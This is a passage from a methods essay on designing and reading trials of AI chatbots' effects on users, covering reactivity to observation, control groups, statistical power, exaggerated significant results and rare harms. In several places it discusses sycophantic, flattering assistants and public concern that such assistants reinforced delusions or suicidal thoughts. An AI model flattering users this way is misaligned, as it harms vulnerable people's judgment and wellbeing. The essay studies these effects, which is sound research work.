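People may also talk to an assistant differently if they expect a researcher to read the conversation. Karnam and colleagues compared 300 people who donated their ordinary ChatGPT histories with 300 heavy users of WildChat, who knew from the start that their chats would be shared. The WildChat users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 for the donors. Knowing that their chats would be shared may have made the WildChat users more guarded, but the two services also differ in other ways and may attract different people or tasks.

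Guingrich and Graziano waited until the final interview to ask whether they could collect people's Replika chats, because knowing about the request earlier might have changed what people wrote. Waiting probably helped only a little, since participants already had to send in screenshots of their sessions and had been told not to share sensitive or identifying information.

The ethical problem is that people chatted for three weeks without knowing that a researcher would ask to read all their conversations. They could refuse, but saying no to a researcher on a Zoom call after three weeks of paid participation is harder than declining on a form on the first day. The people with the most private conversations may also be the most likely to refuse, which would leave a record with fewer private conversations than the one the researchers were trying to protect.

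Waiting until the end of a study to ask for people's conversations seems defensible when the conversations are fairly harmless and people can refuse without penalty. If they are likely to discuss abuse or suicide, they should know beforehand who might read what they write. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone at the start that the researchers may later ask for some conversations. Researchers could also ask a random half at the start and the other half at the end, then compare how long and how often the two halves chatted, which would directly measure the effect of expecting a reader.

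### When the novelty wears off

A new assistant can be exciting for a few days and dull after three weeks. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven five-minute conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. Participants liked it less and told it less about themselves over time. The study had no control group, so part of the decline may have come from participants tiring of the questionnaires. Mitsuku also predates ChatGPT, and people may take longer to tire of current assistants.

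Later trials show more mixed results. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral assistants over three weeks, though the assistants remembered nothing from earlier conversations. Other ratings taken after each conversation, such as how good people felt, stayed level or fell slightly. Four weeks after the trial by Guingrich and Graziano ended, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up had kept using it without being paid, compared with 62% of the word-game group who had kept playing.

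Researchers can separate boredom with the assistant from boredom with the survey by giving people the assistant at different times. For example, everyone might answer weekly questions for six weeks, with a random half getting the assistant in week one and the rest in week three. By the end of week four, the first group has used it for four weeks and the second for two, but both have answered the same number of surveys. Any difference in their answers then reflects how long they have had the assistant, apart from chance and uneven dropout.

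### What each control group rules out

Everyone in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues used an assistant, so the rise in closeness and perceived competence could come from repeated exposure to the chatbot or from rating it every day. Between the first and fifth sessions, closeness rose by about 0.6 points, or roughly 0.35 of the standard deviation of people's usual levels. Certainty rose by about the same fraction among the students Ottenstein and colleagues prompted in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Practice might well make it easier to rate one's own mood, but it is less obvious why practice in rating a chatbot would make it feel closer, so exposure is the more plausible explanation for closeness. Still, a rise of this size can occur without any assistant, as it did among the students.

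Repeated asking alone can't explain differences between versions of the assistant, because their users answered the same questions equally often. After the trial, for example, people whose assistant had a summary of their intake questionnaire were 0.30 points more comfortable asking human experts for advice than users of the plain version.

Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI, but it had no tasks between the first and last surveys. The AI groups answered questions every week and after each conversation about a personal dilemma. A difference between these groups and the group without AI could come from the AI, the extra questions or three weeks of thinking about dilemmas. This doesn't affect the trial's main comparison, between the sycophantic and neutral versions of the AI, because those groups had the same schedule.

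| Comparison | Same survey schedule? | What the comparison rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues: personalised or plain assistant | Yes | Repeated asking as the sole cause of a gap between versions | Repeated asking as a cause of changes that all groups shared |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic or neutral assistant | Yes | Extra surveys or use of any assistant as the sole cause | Flattery may change how people react to the questions |
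| Ibrahim and colleagues: assistant or no AI | No | News and other events that affected everyone | Extra surveys, or thinking about dilemmas |
| Guingrich and Graziano: Replika or word games | Yes | Surveys, interviews and daily screenshots as the sole cause | Guesses about the purpose, which may differ between groups |

The word-game group best matches the chatbot group's survey contact. Its members answered the same four surveys, had the same two interviews and sent in the same kind of screenshots. But the same question can affect the two groups differently. On the first day, the researchers asked everyone what would improve their social life, then gave half of them a companion chatbot and the other half a crossword. Those given the chatbot could easily have taken it as the suggested answer.

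### Measuring the effect of being studied

Randomly varying the number of surveys, as in the news experiment, measures the effect of the additional surveys but not of the first one, which everyone has answered. To estimate that effect, researchers can add fresh participants at a later wave and compare their answers with those of existing members. When Pew Research Center did this in August 2020, 24% of the newcomers said they discussed politics nearly every day, compared with 18% of the existing members who had received few surveys about news. Perhaps the first few surveys had already changed how members answered, but people who stay on a panel for years may also differ from new recruits in ways that statistical weights don't fully correct.

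French and colleagues recommend giving all groups in a trial identical measurements. If the questions change both groups' answers by the same amount, subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the effect of being asked. This fails when only one group can act on a question, as when Dora asks her assistant about it and the other group has no assistant to ask.

A Solomon four-group design can detect this. Researchers randomly decide who gets the assistant and, separately, who answers questions at the start. The invented trial below extends the design by also asking the second group every week. It shows average support for nuclear power after a month, on a scale from 0 to 100:

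| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asked only at the end | 41 | 44 |
| Asked at the start and every week | 42 | 47 |

The people who answered at the start averaged 40. Because assignment was random, the others would have averaged about 40 as well. The results fit the equation

y = 41 + 3A + 1Q + 2AQ

where A is 1 for people with the assistant and Q is 1 for people who answered the earlier questions. Those who had both rose by 7 points, which divides into four parts:

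- Events outside the study account for 1 point (41 − 40).
- The assistant alone adds 3 points (44 − 41).
- The earlier questions alone add 1 point (42 − 41).
- The interaction, the extra change when people have both, adds 2 points ((47 − 42) − (44 − 41)).

If researchers questioned both groups every week, as in an ordinary trial, they would find an effect of 47 − 42 = 5 points. That is correct for people who answer weekly surveys, but the effect on ordinary users, who aren't surveyed, is only 3 points. If the researchers questioned only the assistant group during the month, they would find an effect of 47 − 41 = 6 points.

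The interaction is hard to estimate precisely because it combines the errors of four averages. With 400 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20, its standard error is 2 points, as large as the interaction. French and colleagues therefore recommend the design only when several features of a trial suggest that reactivity will be a serious problem. Otherwise, they suggest asking fewer questions, or running a very large trial with no questions at the start and relying on random assignment to make the groups alike.

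A study that tracks several beliefs could partly measure how repeated questioning changes answers without recruiting more people. If it covers six topics, each participant could answer weekly questions about three of them, chosen at random, and about all six at the end. For every topic, half the participants would have answered the question many times and half only once. The topics would need to be unrelated, since weekly questions about electricity prices could also make people think about nuclear power.

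## What sample sizes can detect

Researchers can miss a real effect if they recruit too few people. To assess this risk before a trial, they can calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the trial has a good chance (usually 80%) of finding statistically significant. Statisticians call that chance the trial's power. Readers can do the same calculation for a finished trial, which is most useful when the trial found no significant effect.

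### From group size to detectable effect

Suppose two groups of n people each answer one question at the end of a trial, and we measure the answers in standard deviations. The average of n answers has a standard error of 1/√n, which is roughly how far chance moves it from the true average. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

√(1/n + 1/n) = √(2/n).

In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all trials would miss it, because chance lowers an estimate as often as it raises it. For 80% of trials to find the effect, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So

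minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) · √(2/n) = 2.8 · √(2/n).

J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs randomized trials on poverty, gives a general version of the formula that allows for groups of unequal size. A worked example in *Power analysis* uses standard software to find that the smallest detectable effect with 500 people per group is 0.177 standard deviations, and the formula gives the same number.

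| Trial | People per group | Minimum detectable effect | On a 0–100 slider with a standard deviation of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues (plan) | 4,000 | 0.06 | 1.3 points |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | About 350 | 0.21 | 4.2 points |
| Fang and colleagues, each of nine groups | 109 | 0.38 | 7.6 points |
| Guingrich and Graziano, as assigned | About 91 | 0.42 | 8.3 points |

The first row matches the figure of about 0.06 that Fréget and colleagues published before their trial. None of these trials asked about nuclear power or anything similar, so the last column shows what they could have detected if they had. An average shift of 3 points would be statistically significant in about half of trials with 350 people per group, and in a fifth of trials with 109.

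Fang and colleagues' main comparisons can detect smaller differences than the table suggests. Each version of ChatGPT appears in three of the nine groups, so comparing text with voice involves about 327 people on each side and can detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Guingrich and Graziano set recruitment quotas so that they could compare gender groups, but 9% of their 183 participants, or about 17 people, were non-binary. Comparing them with the roughly 71 women could detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

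### What raises and lowers the limit

The limit falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Researchers can often lower it more cheaply in other ways, but some features of real trials raise it. The table starts with 100 people per group, where the limit is 0.40, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Multiply by | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for a starting score that correlates at r = 0.5 with the final one | √(1 − r²) = 0.87 | 0.34 |
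| Average 28 answers per person, with an intraclass correlation of ρ = 0.5 | √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/28) = 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Lose 20% of each group | 1/√0.8 = 1.12 | 0.44 |
| Raise the share who use the assistant by only 40 percentage points | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 0.99 |
| Test five outcomes at the 1% level instead of one at 5% | 3.42/2.80 = 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Compare the effects in two equal halves of the sample | 2 | 0.79 |

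Adjusting for people's starting scores reduces the number of people a study needs, because only the part of the final score that the starting score doesn't predict adds noise to the comparison. If the two scores have a correlation of r, that part accounts for 1 − r² of the variance, so the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r². The *Physical ExeRcise Following Esophageal Cancer Treatment (PERFECT) study* found a correlation of 0.4 in earlier trials and reduced its target from 60 patients a group to 51 (60 × 0.84, plus one extra person).

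*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) examined how strongly patients' repeated ratings correlate in real trials. Most of the correlations lie between 0.4 and 0.6, according to a correction to the paper, so adjusting for starting scores would typically lower the smallest detectable effect by 8% to 20%. The correlation tends to fall as a trial gets longer (*Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means*), so a year-long study gains less from the adjustment.

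Simply subtracting the starting score makes individual change scores unreliable, and it also works less well for groups. It multiplies the limit by √(2(1 − r)), which leaves the limit unchanged at r = 0.5 and raises it at lower correlations.

**Repeated answers.** Averaging a person's answers reduces day-to-day variation but leaves the stable differences between people, which make up a share ρ of the total variance. With ρ = 0.5, three answers per person lower the limit from 0.40 to 0.32, but 28 lower it only to 0.29, and no number of answers brings it below 0.28. *Two to five repeated measurements per patient reduced the required sample size* found a similar pattern in data from a trial of patients with rheumatic diseases. Three measurements cut the required sample by 21% and five by 27%, about what the formula gives for ρ = 0.67.

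McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, recommends repeated measurement for noisy outcomes such as business profits, but not for stable ones such as test scores. Someone's confidence in today's decision is probably noisy, and their self-esteem more stable. For a stable belief, researchers gain more from a good baseline measurement. In the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, McKenzie adds that dividing the same month into ever shorter intervals doesn't create new information. If someone answers five questions in one afternoon, a bad mood may affect all five answers.

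Averaging also changes what the trial measures. If an effect grows steadily to 0.30 standard deviations on day 28, its average over the month is only about 0.16. With 100 people a group and ρ = 0.5, comparing the final answers has a 56% chance of finding the effect, while comparing the monthly averages has a 33% chance, despite using 28 times as many answers.

When researchers use a starting score and several later answers together, the multiplier becomes

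√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/T − r²),

where T is the number of later answers and r is the correlation of each one with the starting score. With ρ and r both at 0.5 and 28 answers, the limit falls from 0.40 to 0.21. *The optimal pre-post allocation for randomized clinical trials* takes its example from a trial of Beat the Blues, an interactive multimedia program, where r was 0.52 and ρ was 0.77. The formula implies that four follow-ups instead of one would save about 24% of participants. Adding a second measurement at the start raises the saving to only 28%.

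Dropout raised the limit for Fang and colleagues' study from 0.24 to 0.38. They enrolled 2,539 people, or about 282 in each of nine groups, and 109 remained in each. The increase reflects only the loss of precision. Trimming bounds address the possibility that different kinds of people left each group.

When only some people comply with a request to change their behaviour, the average effect on the group is diluted. J-PAL points out that if half the treatment group and nobody in the comparison group takes part, a trial needs four times as many people as it would with full compliance. Even in the French trial, the smallest detectable effect on the people it moved to use AI daily would be about 0.16 if they made up 40% of the sample.

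**Many outcomes.** Researchers who test many outcomes demand stronger evidence for each, to reduce false positives. The French plan's limit doesn't account for this. Testing each of the five measures in its family of well-being outcomes at the 1% level would raise the limit from 0.06 to 0.08. The planned Romano–Wolf correction is usually less strict, because it accounts for the tendency of measures such as loneliness and depression to move together.

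Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, allowed for the correction from the start. They planned for 380 people a group and at least 90% power to detect an effect of d = 0.30. With groups that size, an effect of 0.30 is 4.1 standard errors. For 90% power, the true effect must exceed the significance threshold by 1.28 standard errors, so the threshold can be as high as about 2.85 standard errors. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004, which is strict enough to correct for a dozen tests.

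They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with a threshold of 0.05 · k/m. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, as does every smaller one. With 12 tests, a single real effect would need a p-value below about 0.004, but if six p-values were below 0.025, all six would count as significant.

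**Subgroups.** Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample, such as lonelier and less lonely people, takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Each half gives a noisier estimate, and the difference between them includes the errors of both, so the standard error doubles. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare people above and below a loneliness score close to the median. The smallest difference they could detect in that comparison is about 0.13. For a comparison of two of their five age groups, it would be about 0.20 if the groups were equally large.

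Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether flattery had different effects on people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, and found no such pattern in their main outcomes. They conclude that flattery can have lasting effects "even on the median user". But with 350 people per group, they would probably have missed a difference in effect between two halves of the sample if it was smaller than 0.42 standard deviations, which is twice the average effects they reported. An average effect of 0.20 could also arise if a fifth of users changed by one standard deviation and nobody else changed.

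### More prompts or more people

Extra prompts do far more for questions about moments than for questions about groups. Comparing how capable people feel just after using an assistant with how they feel at other times cancels out the stable differences that limit the group comparison. For N people with T answers each, the approximate limit is

2.8 · √((1 − ρ) / (N · T · p(1 − p))),

where p is the share of each person's answers that follow use. The table assumes 200 people, ρ = 0.5 and p = 0.5.

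| Answers per person | Limit for comparing two groups of 100 | Limit for comparing moments within all 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Impossible |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 28 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 52 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Going from 4 to 52 answers per person lowers the group limit by a tenth and the within-person limit by almost three quarters. The within-person gain is smaller in practice if the assistant's effect varies between people. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, the within-person limit for 200 people can't fall below 0.06, however many answers each person gives. A lower limit also doesn't make the comparison fairer, because people chose when to open the assistant instead of being randomly assigned times.

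### When to simulate

The formulas assume that any two of a person's answers are equally similar, whether they are a day or a month apart, but answers from neighbouring days are usually more alike. In *Panel Data and Experimental Design*, Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2019) used simulated and real data to test the usual formula for trials that compare changes from before to after treatment. Trials planned with it tended to have far more power than intended if they had few waves, and far less if they had many.

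McKenzie suggests using the average correlation when correlations between waves vary. Burlig and colleagues found that this works with one wave before treatment and one after, but not in longer panels. They derived a formula that allows for changing correlations, and *Serial-correlation-robust power calculation for the analysis-of-covariance estimator* gives one for trials that adjust for starting scores. Some sample-size software still relies on oversimplified correlation patterns, according to *Selecting a sample size for studies with repeated measures*.

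When correlations are uneven, dropout grows over time or the study has three groups, it is often easier to estimate power by simulation. In the procedure J-PAL describes, researchers create an artificial dataset that contains an effect of known size, run the planned analysis on it, and repeat this at least 1,000 times. The share of runs with a significant result is the estimated power. Akbulut and colleagues used 5,000 runs, enough to estimate a power of 90% to within about one percentage point. Researchers should make pessimistic assumptions about whatever they are least sure of, such as how many people will still be answering in week four.

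### Which standard deviation

Before comparing a trial's published d with its detection limit, or with the d from another trial, readers have to check what the researchers divided by to calculate d.

Akbulut and colleagues calculate d by dividing by the residual standard deviation. For closeness to the chatbot, this is about 0.8 points, less than half the spread of about 1.7 points between people. Users of the version with a questionnaire summary rated closeness 0.062 points higher than users of the plain version, which the paper reports as d = 0.08. Dividing by the spread between people, as Ibrahim and colleagues do for repeated outcomes, gives d = 0.04.

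The same choice of units affects whether the trial met its own target. The standard error of that difference is about 0.13 points, so the smallest detectable difference in closeness is about 0.37 points. That is 0.22 in units of the spread between people, which is below the planned 0.30. In the residual units that the paper uses for its results, it is about 0.47, so the trial could not have detected a d of 0.30 on that scale.

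Before-and-after studies often use another denominator, the standard deviation of people's changes. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* calculates that about 34 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.5 in these units. If the before and after scores correlate at 0.9, changes vary less than half as much as the scores themselves, so 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary d of only 0.22. The simplest remedy is to report the difference in points and every standard deviation a reader might want.

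### Why significant results can be too large

Suppose that three weeks with a flattering assistant lower people's satisfaction with their social lives by 0.10 standard deviations. With 350 people in each group, the standard error is 0.076, so only estimates of at least 0.15 are significant. About 26% of trials would produce a significant estimate, and all of those estimates would exaggerate the effect. Their average would be 0.19, almost twice the true effect.

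Ibrahim and colleagues' two main significant effects were 0.20 and 0.19. These estimates may be accurate, but a true effect half that size would produce similar estimates in the trials that happened to reach significance. If the true effect were at the detection limit of 0.21, significant estimates would be only about 12% too large on average. *Dyslexia treatment studies* defines the exaggeration ratio as the average significant estimate divided by the true effect, and treats 1.1 as acceptable.

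Exaggerated results also lead to small follow-up studies. J-PAL warns that published effects are usually optimistic as a basis for planning. A team that expected an effect of 0.20 would recruit 392 people per group. If the true effect were 0.10, the team would have only a 29% chance of finding it and would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance.

A significant result far below the detection limit is worth checking. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, voice users ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale. Starting loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 and predicted final scores with a coefficient of 0.88. If final scores were equally spread out, the standard error should be about 0.029 points and the detection limit about 0.08. But the published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.014. A correlation of about 0.97 between starting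 and final scores would explain this, but that is implausible for a loneliness questionnaire. Another possible explanation is that the analysis treated each person's four weekly records as four separate people, which would halve the standard error. Unless something else explains the small standard error, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Reading a null result

"No significant effect" can mean that any effect is probably tiny or that the trial had little chance of detecting one. The confidence interval shows which. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness between their Replika and word-game groups. With 78 and 77 people left at the end, the 95% interval for a comparison of final scores extends about 0.31 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, the chatbot could have made people noticeably more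 or less lonely.

If talking to a chatbot changed loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, a trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's would have about a 10% chance of detecting the effect. Fréget and colleagues planned their trial to have a more than 99% chance of detecting an effect that size.

Akbulut and colleagues' null result on self-efficacy is much more informative. People whose assistant had the questionnaire summary ended 0.001 points below users of the plain version on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.04. The 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.08, so five days with this personalisation probably changed how capable people felt by less than a tenth of a point. For the version with a memory, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.03. These comparisons can't detect an effect that all three versions shared.

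Whether a tenth of a point is negligible depends on the question, and researchers should decide that before they see the results. They can then check whether the whole interval lies inside the range they consider too small to matter. If the interval includes both zero and an effect large enough to matter, the result is inconclusive.

### Rare, severe changes

Averages can also hide severe changes in a few people. Ibrahim and colleagues note that public concern about flattering assistants has focused on cases in which they reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts. If an assistant moved 0.3% of its users by three standard deviations and had no effect on the rest, the average would change by 0.009 standard deviations. Detecting that change would take more than 190,000 people in each group.

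Researchers can count cases instead. If each person has a probability p of developing a delusion during the study, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Fang and colleagues didn't measure delusions. If they had and found none among the 981 people who completed the trial, the true rate could still have been about 0.3%, or 300,000 people among a hundred million users. Researchers need about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case when the rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.

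A single case of delusion wouldn't show that the assistant caused it, since some people develop delusions without using an assistant. If the rate were 1 in 1,000 without an assistant and 2 in 1,000 with one, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The people at risk may also be missing from the trials. More than half of those who enrolled in the 28-day study are not among the 981, and someone losing touch with reality might well stop filling in surveys. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use and saw none, and their heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. If delusions develop mainly in people who talk to an assistant for hours every night, such a trial would include almost nobody at risk, however many people it recruited. It would be more practical to start with people who have developed delusions and compare their earlier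 chat histories with those of similar people who haven't.
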